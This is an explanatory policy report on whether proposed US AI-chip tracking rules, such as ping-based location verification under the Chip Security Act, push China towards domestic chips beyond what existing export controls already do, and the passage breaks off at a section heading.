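# Do chip tracking rules push China towards its own AI chips beyond what export controls already do?

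## What chip tracking rules add to existing export controls

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods may go to which foreign buyers. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep the most capable AI chips out of China. An AI chip is a processor built to train or run AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips in dispute, and Huawei's Ascend series is the best-known Chinese alternative.

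Export controls determine who may buy a chip, but they give officials little information about where it goes once a lawful buyer in a third country has it. Some exported chips illegally reach Chinese users, which officials call diversion or smuggling. Congress is close to adopting a chip security mandate, which would require exported AI chips to be equipped or monitored so that authorities can detect diversion. In practice, this mainly means location verification, which uses signals, software or inspections to confirm which country or site a chip is in.

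Critics say that a chip tracking mandate will speed up indigenization, China's replacement of foreign chips, tools and software with its own. Others reply that China chose that course a decade before anyone proposed tracking, and that export controls had already left it little choice. A more hopeful view is that tracking relieves the pressure on China to indigenize, because Washington can allow freer sales of chips it can locate.

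### The controls already in force

The existing controls began on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, restricted exports to China of advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. On 17 October 2023, BIS extended its licensing requirements to less powerful chips and to more countries, including Vietnam, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. According to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), BIS made these changes because Chinese entities had used third countries to divert restricted items or gain access to them.

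Nvidia had designed weaker chips for the Chinese market, and in 2025 Washington began requiring a licence for one of them, the H20. But from December 2025 the Trump administration allowed case-by-case sales of the more powerful H200 to Chinese customers. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported in December 2026 that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s, although its sales of less advanced chips to the region brought in $2.4 billion in the three months to October.

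A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could often still rent computing power from chips in a data centre abroad. The legal position of this practice, known as remote access, was unsettled, and BIS had advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, since the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes how an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 broke with that guidance. The rule requires a licence when a supplier knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company with a Chinese parent more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a regulatory score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips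 Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100s. The same threshold applies to companies from Macau and from the other countries under a US arms embargo.

The rule can also apply to chips that left the United States long ago. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre's operator needs authorization once the centre starts renting restricted amounts of computing power to a Chinese company. Operators who already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence.

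The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for certain American companies. BIS cited the risk of diversion as its reason for choosing these countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, where transactions among preapproved entities are exempt.

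Existing export controls work largely through licences, customer checks and record-keeping. An exporter must keep documents showing who owns the data centre's customers, and a data centre's refusal to supply them is a red flag. A tracking mandate would add an independent check of whether the chips are at the location recorded in the documents, which the current paperwork does not provide.

### What the Chip Security Act requires

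Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan later offered a fuller version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 28 June 2026).

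Under that wording, the Commerce Secretary must require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip exported to, re-exported to or transferred within a foreign country. This would include an H200 sent to Oslo as well as one licensed for sale in Beijing. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern, which includes any country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Covered products are AI processors for data centres and the computers that contain them, but not ordinary central processors, network switches or chips inside the United States. The duties fall on companies that design, sell, ship or hold the chips, but not on those that only manufacture them.

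Press summaries often describe the bill as a duty to track chips electronically, which is narrower than the text. Commerce could accept any of the following:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- periodic attestations by an American company, or another that Commerce deems reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- ping-based location verification, which times a chip's reply to a server at a known place;
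- any other method that shows with significant confidence that no illegal diversion has occurred.

The Secretary may also vary the mechanism by region and by customer, so a Norwegian university and a new Malaysian cloud company could face quite different duties. A mandate that consisted mainly of audits would add nothing new to the chip itself. Much of the argument about Chinese distrust therefore depends on which option Commerce picks.

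From enactment, Commerce would have 210 days to report to Congress on the mechanisms it favours, 270 days to propose regulations, and one year to finish them and bring the requirement into force. If the Act became law in December 2026, the requirement would bind exporters by about December 2027. Commerce must also assess within two years of enactment whether stronger mechanisms are worthwhile, and it may then take up to two more years to require them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) puts the outer limit for stronger mechanisms at about four years and points out that the May 2025 bill allowed only 180 days for the basic requirement. Rehman, a self-described non-lawyer, is critical of the Act and wants faster action.

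The drafts have softened in other ways too. The March text, as Rehman quotes it, required Commerce to write a rule making companies report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not reached a prohibited user. Under the June text, the rule only "may include" this duty. Commerce may also keep a register of every exported chip's location and user, but is not required to. A weaker mandate would presumably catch fewer smuggled chips and give Chinese buyers less to object to.

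The June wording partly addresses the fear that tracked chips can be controlled remotely. It does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence (which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area) or any location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware. But Commerce could still pursue such features under its other powers, which another clause expressly preserves, and the later assessment is to examine methods for preventing "unauthorized use". A suspicious reader in Beijing could read these provisions as leaving room for remote control, whatever the drafters intended.

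The drafters also foresaw the objection that tracking might help foreign chipmakers. Commerce would have to compare foreign AI chips with American ones every year, and it could waive the requirements if they hurt American competitiveness. But the conditions for a waiver are strict. The Secretary must find that the requirements place an undue burden on competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that other export powers have failed to deal with a volume of untracked foreign chips. The Secretary must then send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis 30 days before the waiver. Buyers would already have switched to foreign chips by the time anyone could document all this.

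The direct cost to government is small. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which covers the March version of the bill, the Congressional Budget Office estimates that the Act would require ten extra BIS staff and $12 million of spending through 2031. It expects BIS to deny more export licences because of the Act, but very few additional people or firms to be penalised. The estimate excludes what exporters would pay to install and run the mechanisms as a condition of a licence, because federal budget law does not count licence conditions as mandates.

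### Where the bill stands

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two related bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets military policy. Beijing called the curbs a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by an unusually narrow 216 to 212 (WKNO, *House passes Pentagon funding and limits on stock trades*, 2026), and the House and Senate then had to agree on a common text.

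Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle to including the chip measures. He endorsed them on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which relayed Politico's reporting. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Eastland's sources said that the bills had changed little. At the time of her report, the final package was unpublished but expected within days, so the June wording is only a guide to the final text. Congress had yet to pass the package, but enactment looked likely because defence authorization acts have passed every year for half a century.

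The two companion bills make it harder to isolate the effect of tracking. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also has provisions on remote access and, according to a Reuters summary in The Standard, would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules. The Match Act, or Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026), covers chipmaking machines. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, where the toolmakers ASML and Tokyo Electron are based, and then impose controls on foreign companies directly. The latest version would require toolmakers to get American permission before servicing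 restricted machines in China, while an earlier draft banned such servicing outright.

If these measures become law in one package, Chinese purchases of domestic chips may well rise in 2027 and 2028, and tracking would be only one possible explanation. The AI Overwatch Act would bar Chinese buyers from Blackwell-level chips for at least 18 months. The Match Act would give China more reason to build its own chipmaking tools, but would make it harder to expand chip output in the meantime.

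### How a ping bounds a chip's location

One of the permitted mechanisms is the ping, which sets an upper limit on the distance between a chip and a "landmark" server at a known location. It works because no signal can travel faster than light.

The server sends the chip a new random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. The server checks the signature to confirm that the right chip answered. Because the number is new, nobody can have recorded the answer in advance. The server also measures the time between sending the number and receiving the reply.

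Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches the server 10 milliseconds after the server sends its request, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km out and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore and the buyer's data centre is in Malaysia, this rules out the chip being in China, though it doesn't prove that the chip is in the right building. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 km from Singapore, so the round trip would take 26 milliseconds even over a perfectly straight cable.

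Cables don't run straight, routers hold data in queues, and the chip takes time to sign its reply. These delays make a chip look farther away than it is, never nearer, so an honest owner can fail the test. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 4,000 km, which from Singapore includes much of China. The remedy is to repeat the ping, keep the fastest reply and place landmark servers close to the sites in question. To make a chip in Shenzhen pass as one in Malaysia, a smuggler has to get the secret key out of the chip and onto a machine near the server, so the scheme works only if the chip protects its key.

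A ping reveals a chip's location or fails to confirm it, but it does not disable the chip, so somebody has to act on the result. A smuggled chip kept off the public network will not respond, and a missing response is useful only if the exporter has to investigate and report it. That is why the change from compulsory to optional reporting matters. A ping also does not show who is using the chip. A processor may be where its licence says while a Chinese company rents it remotely from Hangzhou, and the remote-access rule has to deal with that case.

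### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data centres introduced in December 2025, already does part of this work. The customer installs an open-source program on its servers, which reads data from the chips and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service. The service estimates a chip's location from chip data and network delay, much like a ping, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips can also prove cryptographically that they are genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, work with the service but do not get that check.

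Nvidia's monitoring software can observe chips but cannot switch them off or change how they behave. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs thought it a poor defence against smuggling because it was voluntary at first, so an operator with something to hide could decline to install it. Nvidia has since reportedly begun requiring enrolment, starting with Southeast Asian companies that want official cloud partner status, which brings preferred access to scarce chips.

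On 30 November 2026, days before its chief executive Jensen Huang faced questions in the Senate, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud providers that specialize in AI computing) outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, so that they can show BIS auditors which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the service covers more than 100,000 processors and that Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia gave no timetable, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it disclosed no penalties. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier argued that chip tracking was untested and possibly infeasible, but that argument is now difficult to maintain.

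Nvidia's announcement makes it harder to isolate the effect of a tracking mandate. If Nvidia acted because it expected the Chip Security Act, then any effect its requirement has on Chinese buyers counts as an effect of the mandate. But if public anger over smuggling would have made Nvidia act anyway, much of the tracking would have happened without a law.

### Marginal pressure and its two baselines

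The dispute is about marginal pressure, the part of China's shift to its own AI chips that tracking rules cause and export controls alone would not. Measuring it requires a baseline for how that shift would have progressed without tracking rules. People use two different baselines, often without saying which.

Chip tracking rules can be compared with existing export controls as written or as enforced. If the controls worked as written, no banned chips would reach China. In practice some do, and authorities believe they are worth billions of dollars.

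How much substitution a tracking mandate causes depends on whether it is compared with export controls as enforced or as written. In a hypothetical case, smugglers would bring 1,000 Nvidia chips into China next year without tracking, and tracking stops 400 of them. The buyers replace 250 of those with Huawei chips of equal computing power and do without the other 150. The mandate has then caused 250 chips' worth of substitution relative to the controls as enforced, but none relative to the controls as written, which already denied those buyers all 1,000.

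A forecast of Huawei's sales should use the export controls as enforced as its baseline. The controls as written are the right baseline for deciding whether tracking has a drawback that the ban itself does not. A legislator who supports the ban cannot consistently treat its enforcement as a drawback specific to tracking, and a critic who counts those 250 chips against the Chip Security Act is objecting to export controls that work. Both baselines have changed since the debate began. The November 2026 rule tightened the controls as written. If that rule and Nvidia's new requirement close leaks, the controls as enforced will move closer to the controls as written, and a tracking mandate will have less effect.

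A mandate could add pressure through four channels:

- **Distrust of the chips.** Chinese buyers may avoid even American chips that they can lawfully buy, for fear that a location mechanism conceals surveillance or remote control. Any substitution that follows counts on both baselines. Its size depends on how many chips Washington still licenses for China and Beijing still lets in.
- **Loss of diverted chips.** Buyers who relied on smuggled hardware may turn to domestic suppliers when the supply dries up. This is the case in the example above, and it counts only against the controls as enforced.
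- **Loss of third-country customers.** A data centre in the Gulf or Southeast Asia might choose Huawei to avoid audits and pings. Chinese makers would gain revenue and experience that help them at home, and the effect would count on both baselines. It presupposes that they have chips to spare for export.
- **Political justification.** Beijing, which has already questioned Nvidia about the security of its chips, could cite the mandate when it orders companies to buy Chinese. This counts on both baselines, but only where the order would not have come anyway, and official statements are poor evidence on that point.

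The answer also matters for future agreements to limit AI development, because inspectors would need to know how many AI chips exist and where they are. Rehman suggests that records of the kind the Act permits could help verify such agreements. But if tracking pushes China to switch sooner to chips without a mechanism that outsiders can check, those records would cover a smaller share of the world's computing power.

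## The case that China was replacing American chips anyway

People who expect a tracking mandate to add little pressure usually argue first that China was already moving quickly to replace American chips before tracking was proposed. China's government adopted a national plan to build up its chip industry in June 2014, almost eleven years before members of Congress introduced the first chip tracking bill in May 2025. In between, Beijing raised three state investment funds for chipmakers, published goals for how much of the country's demand Chinese chips should meet, and told government offices to stop using American processors.

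The ambition is much older than 2014. *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (VerWey, 2019) dates it to 1956, when the State Council, China's cabinet, had scientists draw up a plan that made semiconductors a key priority. By 1985 state factories had imported 24 secondhand production lines, but only one factory met its targets. In the 1990s officials concentrated their money on a few large firms. The project built around one of them, Huajing, took eight years to go from idea to production, and by the time its chips went on sale they lagged behind the market leaders'. Officials kept returning to the goal after such failures, so their commitment to it hardly depended on any one American measure.

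### The 2014 guideline and the Big Fund

The current campaign began on 24 June 2014, when the State Council published a national guideline on integrated circuits, or chips. It would set up a "leading group" of high officials and a national investment fund, according to China Daily's *China announces measures to boost IC industry* (2014). The Wire China's *Big Fund* (2025) translates the guideline's goals, which included industry sales above 350 billion yuan in 2015, growth of more than 20% a year until 2020, and mass production of 16 and 14-nanometre chips by 2020. Nanometre figures label generations of manufacturing technology, with smaller numbers for more advanced ones. By 2030 the main parts of the industry were to reach an advanced international level.

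The government would also buy shares in companies rather than set up production lines itself, as it had in the 1990s, according to *Will new policy in China trigger big changes?*, written for the trade association SEMI. It would do this mainly through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund. The finance ministry held about 37% of the first round, and the other large shareholders included the state tobacco company.

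Fortune (2024) and Caixin Global's *China's Big Fund III Has Record Capital but Faces Larger Hurdles* (2024) give nearly the same figures for the Big Fund's three rounds. Asia Society's *China's Big Fund 3.0* describes what the first two rounds paid for, and Tom's Hardware's *China pours more money into Big Fund III* covers the third.

| Start of round | Capital | Time before the first tracking bill | Main uses |
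|---|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan ($19.5 billion) | More than ten and a half years | Stakes across the industry, including the contract chipmaker SMIC |
| October 2019 | 204.1 billion yuan ($28.7 billion) | About five and a half years | Specialized parts of the supply chain, such as etching and testing equipment |
| May 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | About one year | Chipmaking equipment above all |

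By 2017 the national fund had raised about $21 billion. Provincial and city chip funds had raised more than $80 billion by then, according to an industry estimate that VerWey cites. By 2024 state-led investment since 2014 had passed $150 billion. That is roughly three times what the United States set aside for chip production in its CHIPS Act, according to *Made in China 2025* (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025), an assessment by staff of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

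Some of this money went to waste. Critics faulted the first round for a "scattergun" approach that invited waste and fraud, according to eeNews Europe's *China doubles down on Big Fund with US$47.5 billion third phase*, and Fortune mentions corruption scandals. But the spending also built up China's chip industry. SMIC became the world's third-largest contract chipmaker in early 2024, with 6% of global revenue. Chinese firms' share of the world's capacity for older logic chips (28 nanometres or more) rose from 19% to 33% between 2015 and 2023. AI chips need far more advanced production, where China has made less progress.

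### Made in China 2025 and its disputed targets

On 8 May 2015, ten years before the first tracking bill, the State Council issued *Made in China 2025*, an industrial strategy for ten manufacturing sectors. It says that core technologies were "highly dependent on foreign countries" and urges the country to rely more on Chinese equipment. A month later, according to The Wire China, Premier Li Keqiang told a group of foreign chief executives that "Chinese equipment" should be the core of Made in China. A summary from the time, USITO's *State Council Releases 'China Manufacturing 2025' Plan*, says the government also wanted domestic designs for key general-purpose chips to protect national information security.

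Accounts of the strategy commonly say it set a goal of 40% self-sufficiency in chips by 2020 and 70% by 2025. Tiffert (2023), in *Silicon Triangle*, and CSIS's *China's Pursuit of Semiconductor Independence* both give these figures. But the State Council applied the percentages to "core basic components" and key basic materials for industries ranging from spacecraft to household appliances, and did not single out chips. By August 2020, a state media article, *Self-sufficiency rate of China's chip industry to reach 70%* (Chen, 2020), was reporting 70% as a national aim for chips.

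The figures for chips come from a technical roadmap that an advisory committee led by a vice premier finished in September 2015. CSET published a translation, *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025*, in 2020. The committee expected Chinese output to meet 41% of domestic demand for chips in 2015, 49% in 2020 and 75% in 2030. It wanted Chinese toolmakers to supply half the equipment for several generations of chipmaking, and it expected servers with Chinese central processors to take more than 30% of the Chinese market by 2025. The roadmap was not binding. Analysts usually treat its market-share figures for chips as targets, but they were projections.

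In the roadmap, the committee advised the government to expand the Big Fund or add second and third phases to it. Beijing was therefore considering a third round nine years before it raised one, and before any of the American controls on AI chips. Those controls may still have made the round larger, as Fortune suggests, and the round's emphasis on equipment matches what foreign toolmakers could no longer sell to China.

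The other detail weakens the argument from dates. The committee's list of the kinds of chip that Chinese companies should learn to design includes central processors, memory and reconfigurable chips, but not AI processors. In 2015 few people anywhere were planning around them. The early programmes are good evidence that Beijing wanted its own chip industry, but weaker evidence of how quickly Chinese companies would have given up Nvidia's processors if nobody had pushed them.

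### Orders to state buyers and goals for toolmakers

On 26 December 2023, seventeen months before the tracking bill, Beijing banned the use of American processors from Intel and AMD in government computers and servers. It approved 18 processors from Chinese designers such as Loongson and Phytium instead, and told state-owned companies to move towards Chinese hardware by 2027.

For software, the State Council has relied more on incentives. According to SESEC (2020), a European office that follows Chinese standards policy, the council issued new support policies for the chip and software industries in August 2020, after similar packages in 2001 and 2011. The 2020 policies included tax cuts. Progress has been uneven, and China still depends on foreign suppliers for industrial software, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Made in China 2025 and China's Industrial Policies* (2026).

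The 2023 order shows that Beijing will accept some inconvenience to replace American processors, and that it didn't need a tracking bill as a pretext. But the order covered the central processors in government office computers. The largest Chinese buyers of AI chips are private companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which compete with one another and fall behind if their hardware is slow. Rules for government offices don't show what those companies would have chosen.

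The results for chipmaking equipment were worse. The roadmap's target was for Chinese-made tools to reach 50% in some categories by 2020, but the share was 16% in late 2024. For tools at the 20- to 14-nanometre level, Chinese makers met 9.6% of domestic demand in 2023. The drive for independence also increased China's reliance on foreign equipment. American exports of chipmaking equipment to China have grown nearly fourfold since 2014, the Congressional Research Service notes, because Chinese companies needed foreign machines to make their own chips.

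### The sanctions on ZTE and Huawei

In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, and ZTE had to halt most of its business until the department lifted the ban that summer. The US government restricted Huawei's American suppliers in 2019, and in 2020 it extended the restrictions to foreign companies that used American technology to make Huawei's chips. Huawei announced that production of its Kirin phone processors would stop that September, because the Taiwanese company TSMC could no longer manufacture them.

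Many analysts treat this episode as the turning point. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, prepared for a House committee, acknowledged that China had set out its ambitions in 2014, but argued that the first Trump administration's measures and the export controls of 2022 and 2023 put the effort into "high gear". The earlier measures also kept ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, out of China. Nobody can make the most advanced chips economically without them.

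According to the think tank MERICS, Made in China 2025 was initially meant to keep the country out of the "middle-income trap", in which wages outgrow an economy that still makes simple goods. MERICS says the plan also included self-sufficiency, but technological self-reliance for the sake of economic security fully emerged as a priority only after the launch. Li's remarks in 2015 show that officials already wanted to replace foreign equipment, so the later change was mainly that this goal became more urgent.

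American Affairs' *The Future of China's Semiconductor Industry* recounts that officials in the first Trump administration used chip controls partly to push back against Beijing's subsidies. Those controls then brought on more subsidies. Chinese chip policy has been under American pressure continuously since 2018, so nobody can observe what China would have done without it. But the change in urgency came five to seven years before anyone in Congress proposed tracking chips, so tracking proposals can't have caused it.

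### The plan for 2026 to 2030

Beijing's latest five-year plan is the only major programme here that came after the first tracking bill. The government presented it in March 2026, ten months after the bill was introduced. Chan reports that the plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American-led export controls, with a particular focus on semiconductors. The Congressional Research Service says it continues and deepens work in the Made in China 2025 sectors where China still has gaps.

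The date alone doesn't rule out that tracking influenced this plan, because its drafters could have read the bill and Beijing had already questioned Nvidia about the security of its chips. But Chan ties the "extraordinary measures" to export controls in general, and the choice of sectors follows a list that the government has worked from since 2015. Any influence tracking had was therefore on a course that Beijing had already set. The plan has four years left to run, so it is too early to judge its results.

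Beijing has meanwhile kept trying to obtain foreign chips. Buckley and Barnes report in *China's spies set sights on AI chips years before Nvidia scandal* that the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, has set up a team to help Chinese companies acquire or smuggle them. The government appears to want Nvidia chips now even as it seeks independence from foreign chips in the long term.

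### Why estimates of China's chip share disagree

Published estimates of how much of its own chip demand China meets range from under 10% to over 40%. Three of the best-known estimates are 41%, but they measure different things.

| Estimate | Year | What it describes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 2015 | Chinese output against domestic demand, as the roadmap's authors projected it | CSET |
| About 8% | 2019 | Chips made in China by Chinese-owned firms | CSIS |
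| 16.6% | 2020 | Self-sufficiency in all chips | Blaugher and colleagues |
| 41.4% | 2022 | Value share of domestically produced chips | Wei Shaojun |
| About 30% | End of 2025 (forecast) | Chips bought from local manufacturers | Blaugher and colleagues |
| 41% | 2025 | Chinese companies' share of the AI chip market in China | IDC, as cited by Chan |

Wei Shaojun, a Tsinghua University professor and deputy chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, put the domestic value share at 13% in 2013. By his count, it tripled in nine years. He still judged the 70% goal almost unattainable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Goals of 'Made in China 2025' Are Unachievable*.

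Part of the disagreement is over whether to count chips that foreign firms make in China as Chinese. CSIS found that 16% of the chips used in China were made there, but only half of those came from Chinese firms. The rest came from foreign-owned plants, such as Samsung's memory chip plant in Xi'an. Ownership is a better measure of indigenization than location, because a foreign owner may have to obey foreign export rules.

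The way analysts add up sales also affects the figures. He notes that the 2014 guideline defined industry revenue as the combined sales of design companies, manufacturers, and packaging and testing firms. If a design company pays a manufacturer to make a chip and then sells it, that method counts the manufacturer's work twice. The roadmap may have used a similar method, which would help explain why it gave 41% for 2015 when CSIS found only 16% several years later. Blaugher and colleagues quote two American analysts who thought the roadmap overstated how competitive the industry already was. Some of the gap between target and result therefore existed from the start.

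A supplier's share of units can also differ widely from its share of value. The average vehicle contains more than 1,700 chips. Suppose a carmaker buys 1,700 Chinese chips at a dollar each for one car, and a single American AI processor for $17,000 to train its driving software. Chinese makers would have supplied more than 99.9% of the chips but only about 9% of their total value.

The figures for all chips are a poor measure of what a tracking mandate might change, because the mandate covers AI processors and the machines built around them. Some analysts expect China to become self-sufficient in chips for cars and washing machines by 2030, but its AI companies could still want Nvidia's hardware then. Rhodium Group's *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy*, prepared for the US Chamber of Commerce, found that the results of China's overall industrial strategy had followed the original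 ambitions closely, but that high-end semiconductors remained a serious weakness.

### Whether an early start rules out a speed-up

Tracking did not cause China's drive for its own chips, which began more than ten years before any tracking mandate. But most critics of the Chip Security Act claim instead that tracking will speed the drive up, and the earlier start doesn't rebut that. For example, if Chinese makers would supply 60% of the AI computing power that China buys in 2028 without a mandate and 64% with one, the mandate would have added four percentage points to their share, even though the drive was already under way.

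If Chan is right, American sanctions on Huawei considerably accelerated China's campaign to replace foreign chips, even though by 2018 China already had a national guideline, a Big Fund and a ten-year industrial strategy. An observer at the time could have argued that sanctions would change nothing because Beijing was replacing foreign chips anyway. Supporters of the argument from dates can't cite those sanctions as the turning point and also maintain that outside pressure makes no difference once a plan exists.

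They can fairly answer that the two kinds of pressure are very unequal. The sanctions cut Huawei off from the only company that could make its best chips. A location check leaves a lawful buyer with the same processor as before, plus a reporting duty and perhaps some suspicion. Lawful buyers should therefore react less to a location check than to losing their supplier. But this argument is about the size of the effect, which can't be determined from dates alone.

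A change in the pace of funding would be better evidence. The Big Fund's rounds have come five years apart, so the next would be due in 2029. If Beijing raised a fourth round in 2027, soon after a mandate took effect, that would suggest something had increased the urgency. Even then, the companion bills on Blackwell chips and chipmaking tools would be at least as likely a cause as the mandate.

The missed targets give the critics a stronger argument, because they suggest that state money and plans were not enough. The roadmap projected that Chinese chips would meet about half of domestic demand by 2020, but one estimate that VerWey cites put foreign suppliers' share of Chinese consumption at about 90% in 2018. In AI chips, Nvidia alone held a share of 90% or more before 2023. Private buyers wanted the best processor for the money, and Beijing's plans did little to change that. CEIAS's *Where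 China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) reports that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia for training, largely because its software is more mature. Outside pressure could therefore still have had an effect, since buyers who resisted ten years of official encouragement might respond to a new reason to distrust American chips.

But a missed target can mean that buyers did not want Chinese chips or that manufacturers could not make them. Blaugher and colleagues mostly blame manufacturing, where newcomers faced enormous upfront costs and established foreign firms tightly controlled specialized know-how. In the second part of his study, VerWey predicted that the plans would fall short because China had too few skilled people and faced intense international competition. To the extent that manufacturing limited output, pushing more buyers towards Huawei would mainly have lengthened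 its waiting list. Shortages of high-bandwidth memory and advanced manufacturing capacity still limit output.

Those who think tracking adds little can also accept that outside pressure could once have sped up China's shift to its own chips, but argue that export controls have already had that effect. From October 2022, Washington barred sales of the best American AI chips to China. Tracking can't make a legal purchase of an Nvidia Blackwell less attractive to a company that already can't make one. Chan argues that the controls pushed Chinese AI developers to work with Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, to adapt software to Chinese hardware. These developers are the private buyers the earlier plans had failed to win over, and they made this move before any tracking rule.

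That reply is strong for chips that Washington bans outright, but weaker where Chinese buyers can still get American chips. Nvidia can still lawfully sell them some less advanced chips, and distrust of a tracking mechanism could turn buyers away from those. Other buyers rely on smuggled processors, and Chan lists smuggling among the likely reasons Chinese developers have stayed close behind their American rivals. If the controls had already ended Chinese demand for American chips, the Ministry of State Security would have little reason to keep a team working to obtain them.

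## The case that tracking adds pressure of its own

An export ban limits which chips a customer can buy. A tracking mandate can also change what customers think of the chips still on sale, and the American chip industry's warnings about lost business rest on that difference. For example, a cloud company in Malaysia that can legally buy Nvidia's best processors could still buy them under a tracking mandate, but it may wonder what else the chips transmit to Washington and whether Washington could one day switch them off. A rival that sells chips without such conditions then has a selling point, even if its chips are slower.

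### Suspicion of hidden access

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its president, John Neuffer, said in DQIndia's *Semiconductor Industry Association statement on Chip Security Act* that rushing unproven security features into law risked undermining "global trust in American semiconductor technologies". He thought it would also hurt the US government's effort to sell American chips, models and software abroad as a package.

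Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, argues in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that customers would lose that trust if the government mandated tracking, because it would look as if Washington was tightening its control over American technology. He accepts that a company may have good commercial reasons to check where its chips are. He calls foreign worries about American technology unfounded but expects them to affect sales anyway. He predicts that Chinese companies would advertise their chips as tracking-free, and that buyers would have to choose between better performance and what they took to be better privacy.

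TechNet, which also lobbies for technology companies, argues that a foreign government might believe remote checks let Washington see into systems inside its borders, even if nobody reads any user data. That government could respond by restricting American hardware or requiring alternatives under local control. If TechNet is right, better engineering won't solve the problem, because proving that a ping carries no user data helps only with buyers who believe the proof.

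The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns of a more concrete reason for buyers to distrust tracked chips: hackers who found a flaw in the tracking mechanism could learn where sensitive chips are, or even disable them. Older chips could keep the flaw long after newer designs had removed it. The Center also expects tracking to use some power and processing time, which would make American chips slightly less attractive.

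Nvidia's public position in 2025 was narrower. It objected to built-in kill switches and backdoors, which it wrote would "fracture trust in U.S. technology", but approved of monitoring software that customers know about and control, which could include a location check. It set out this position in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in English and Chinese that August, the week after Chinese regulators summoned the company over its H20 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Nvidia still regarded tracking and backdoors as the same commercial problem, since both could make overseas customers lose trust in it.

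The companies and lobby groups making these predictions have an interest in avoiding the cost of compliance, and none of them names a customer who has turned down American chips because of the bill. The nearest thing to evidence is Flynn's observation that some countries are looking to replace American software with open-source alternatives, and others have banned some American software from government use. The bans suggest that distrust can change what governments buy. But Nvidia processors are harder to replace than software, because open-source software is free to download while substitute chips have to come from a factory with spare capacity.

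Nvidia's later conduct also weakens the prediction. It accepted the risk of losing some foreign neoclouds by requiring them to run its location software from November 2026, though it did so under heavy political pressure. Flynn could answer that customers will tolerate a supplier's rule more readily than a government's, but the difference is small here because Nvidia's rule is meant to help the same government's auditors.

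Chinese state media have an interest in sustaining the suspicion. In August 2025, CGTN's *Will your next chip come with a tracker?* presented the bill as a threat to global supply chains and mentioned reports of tracking devices in some American exports. Readers of such coverage may never learn that Commerce could satisfy the law with an annual inventory.

### The fear of remote disabling

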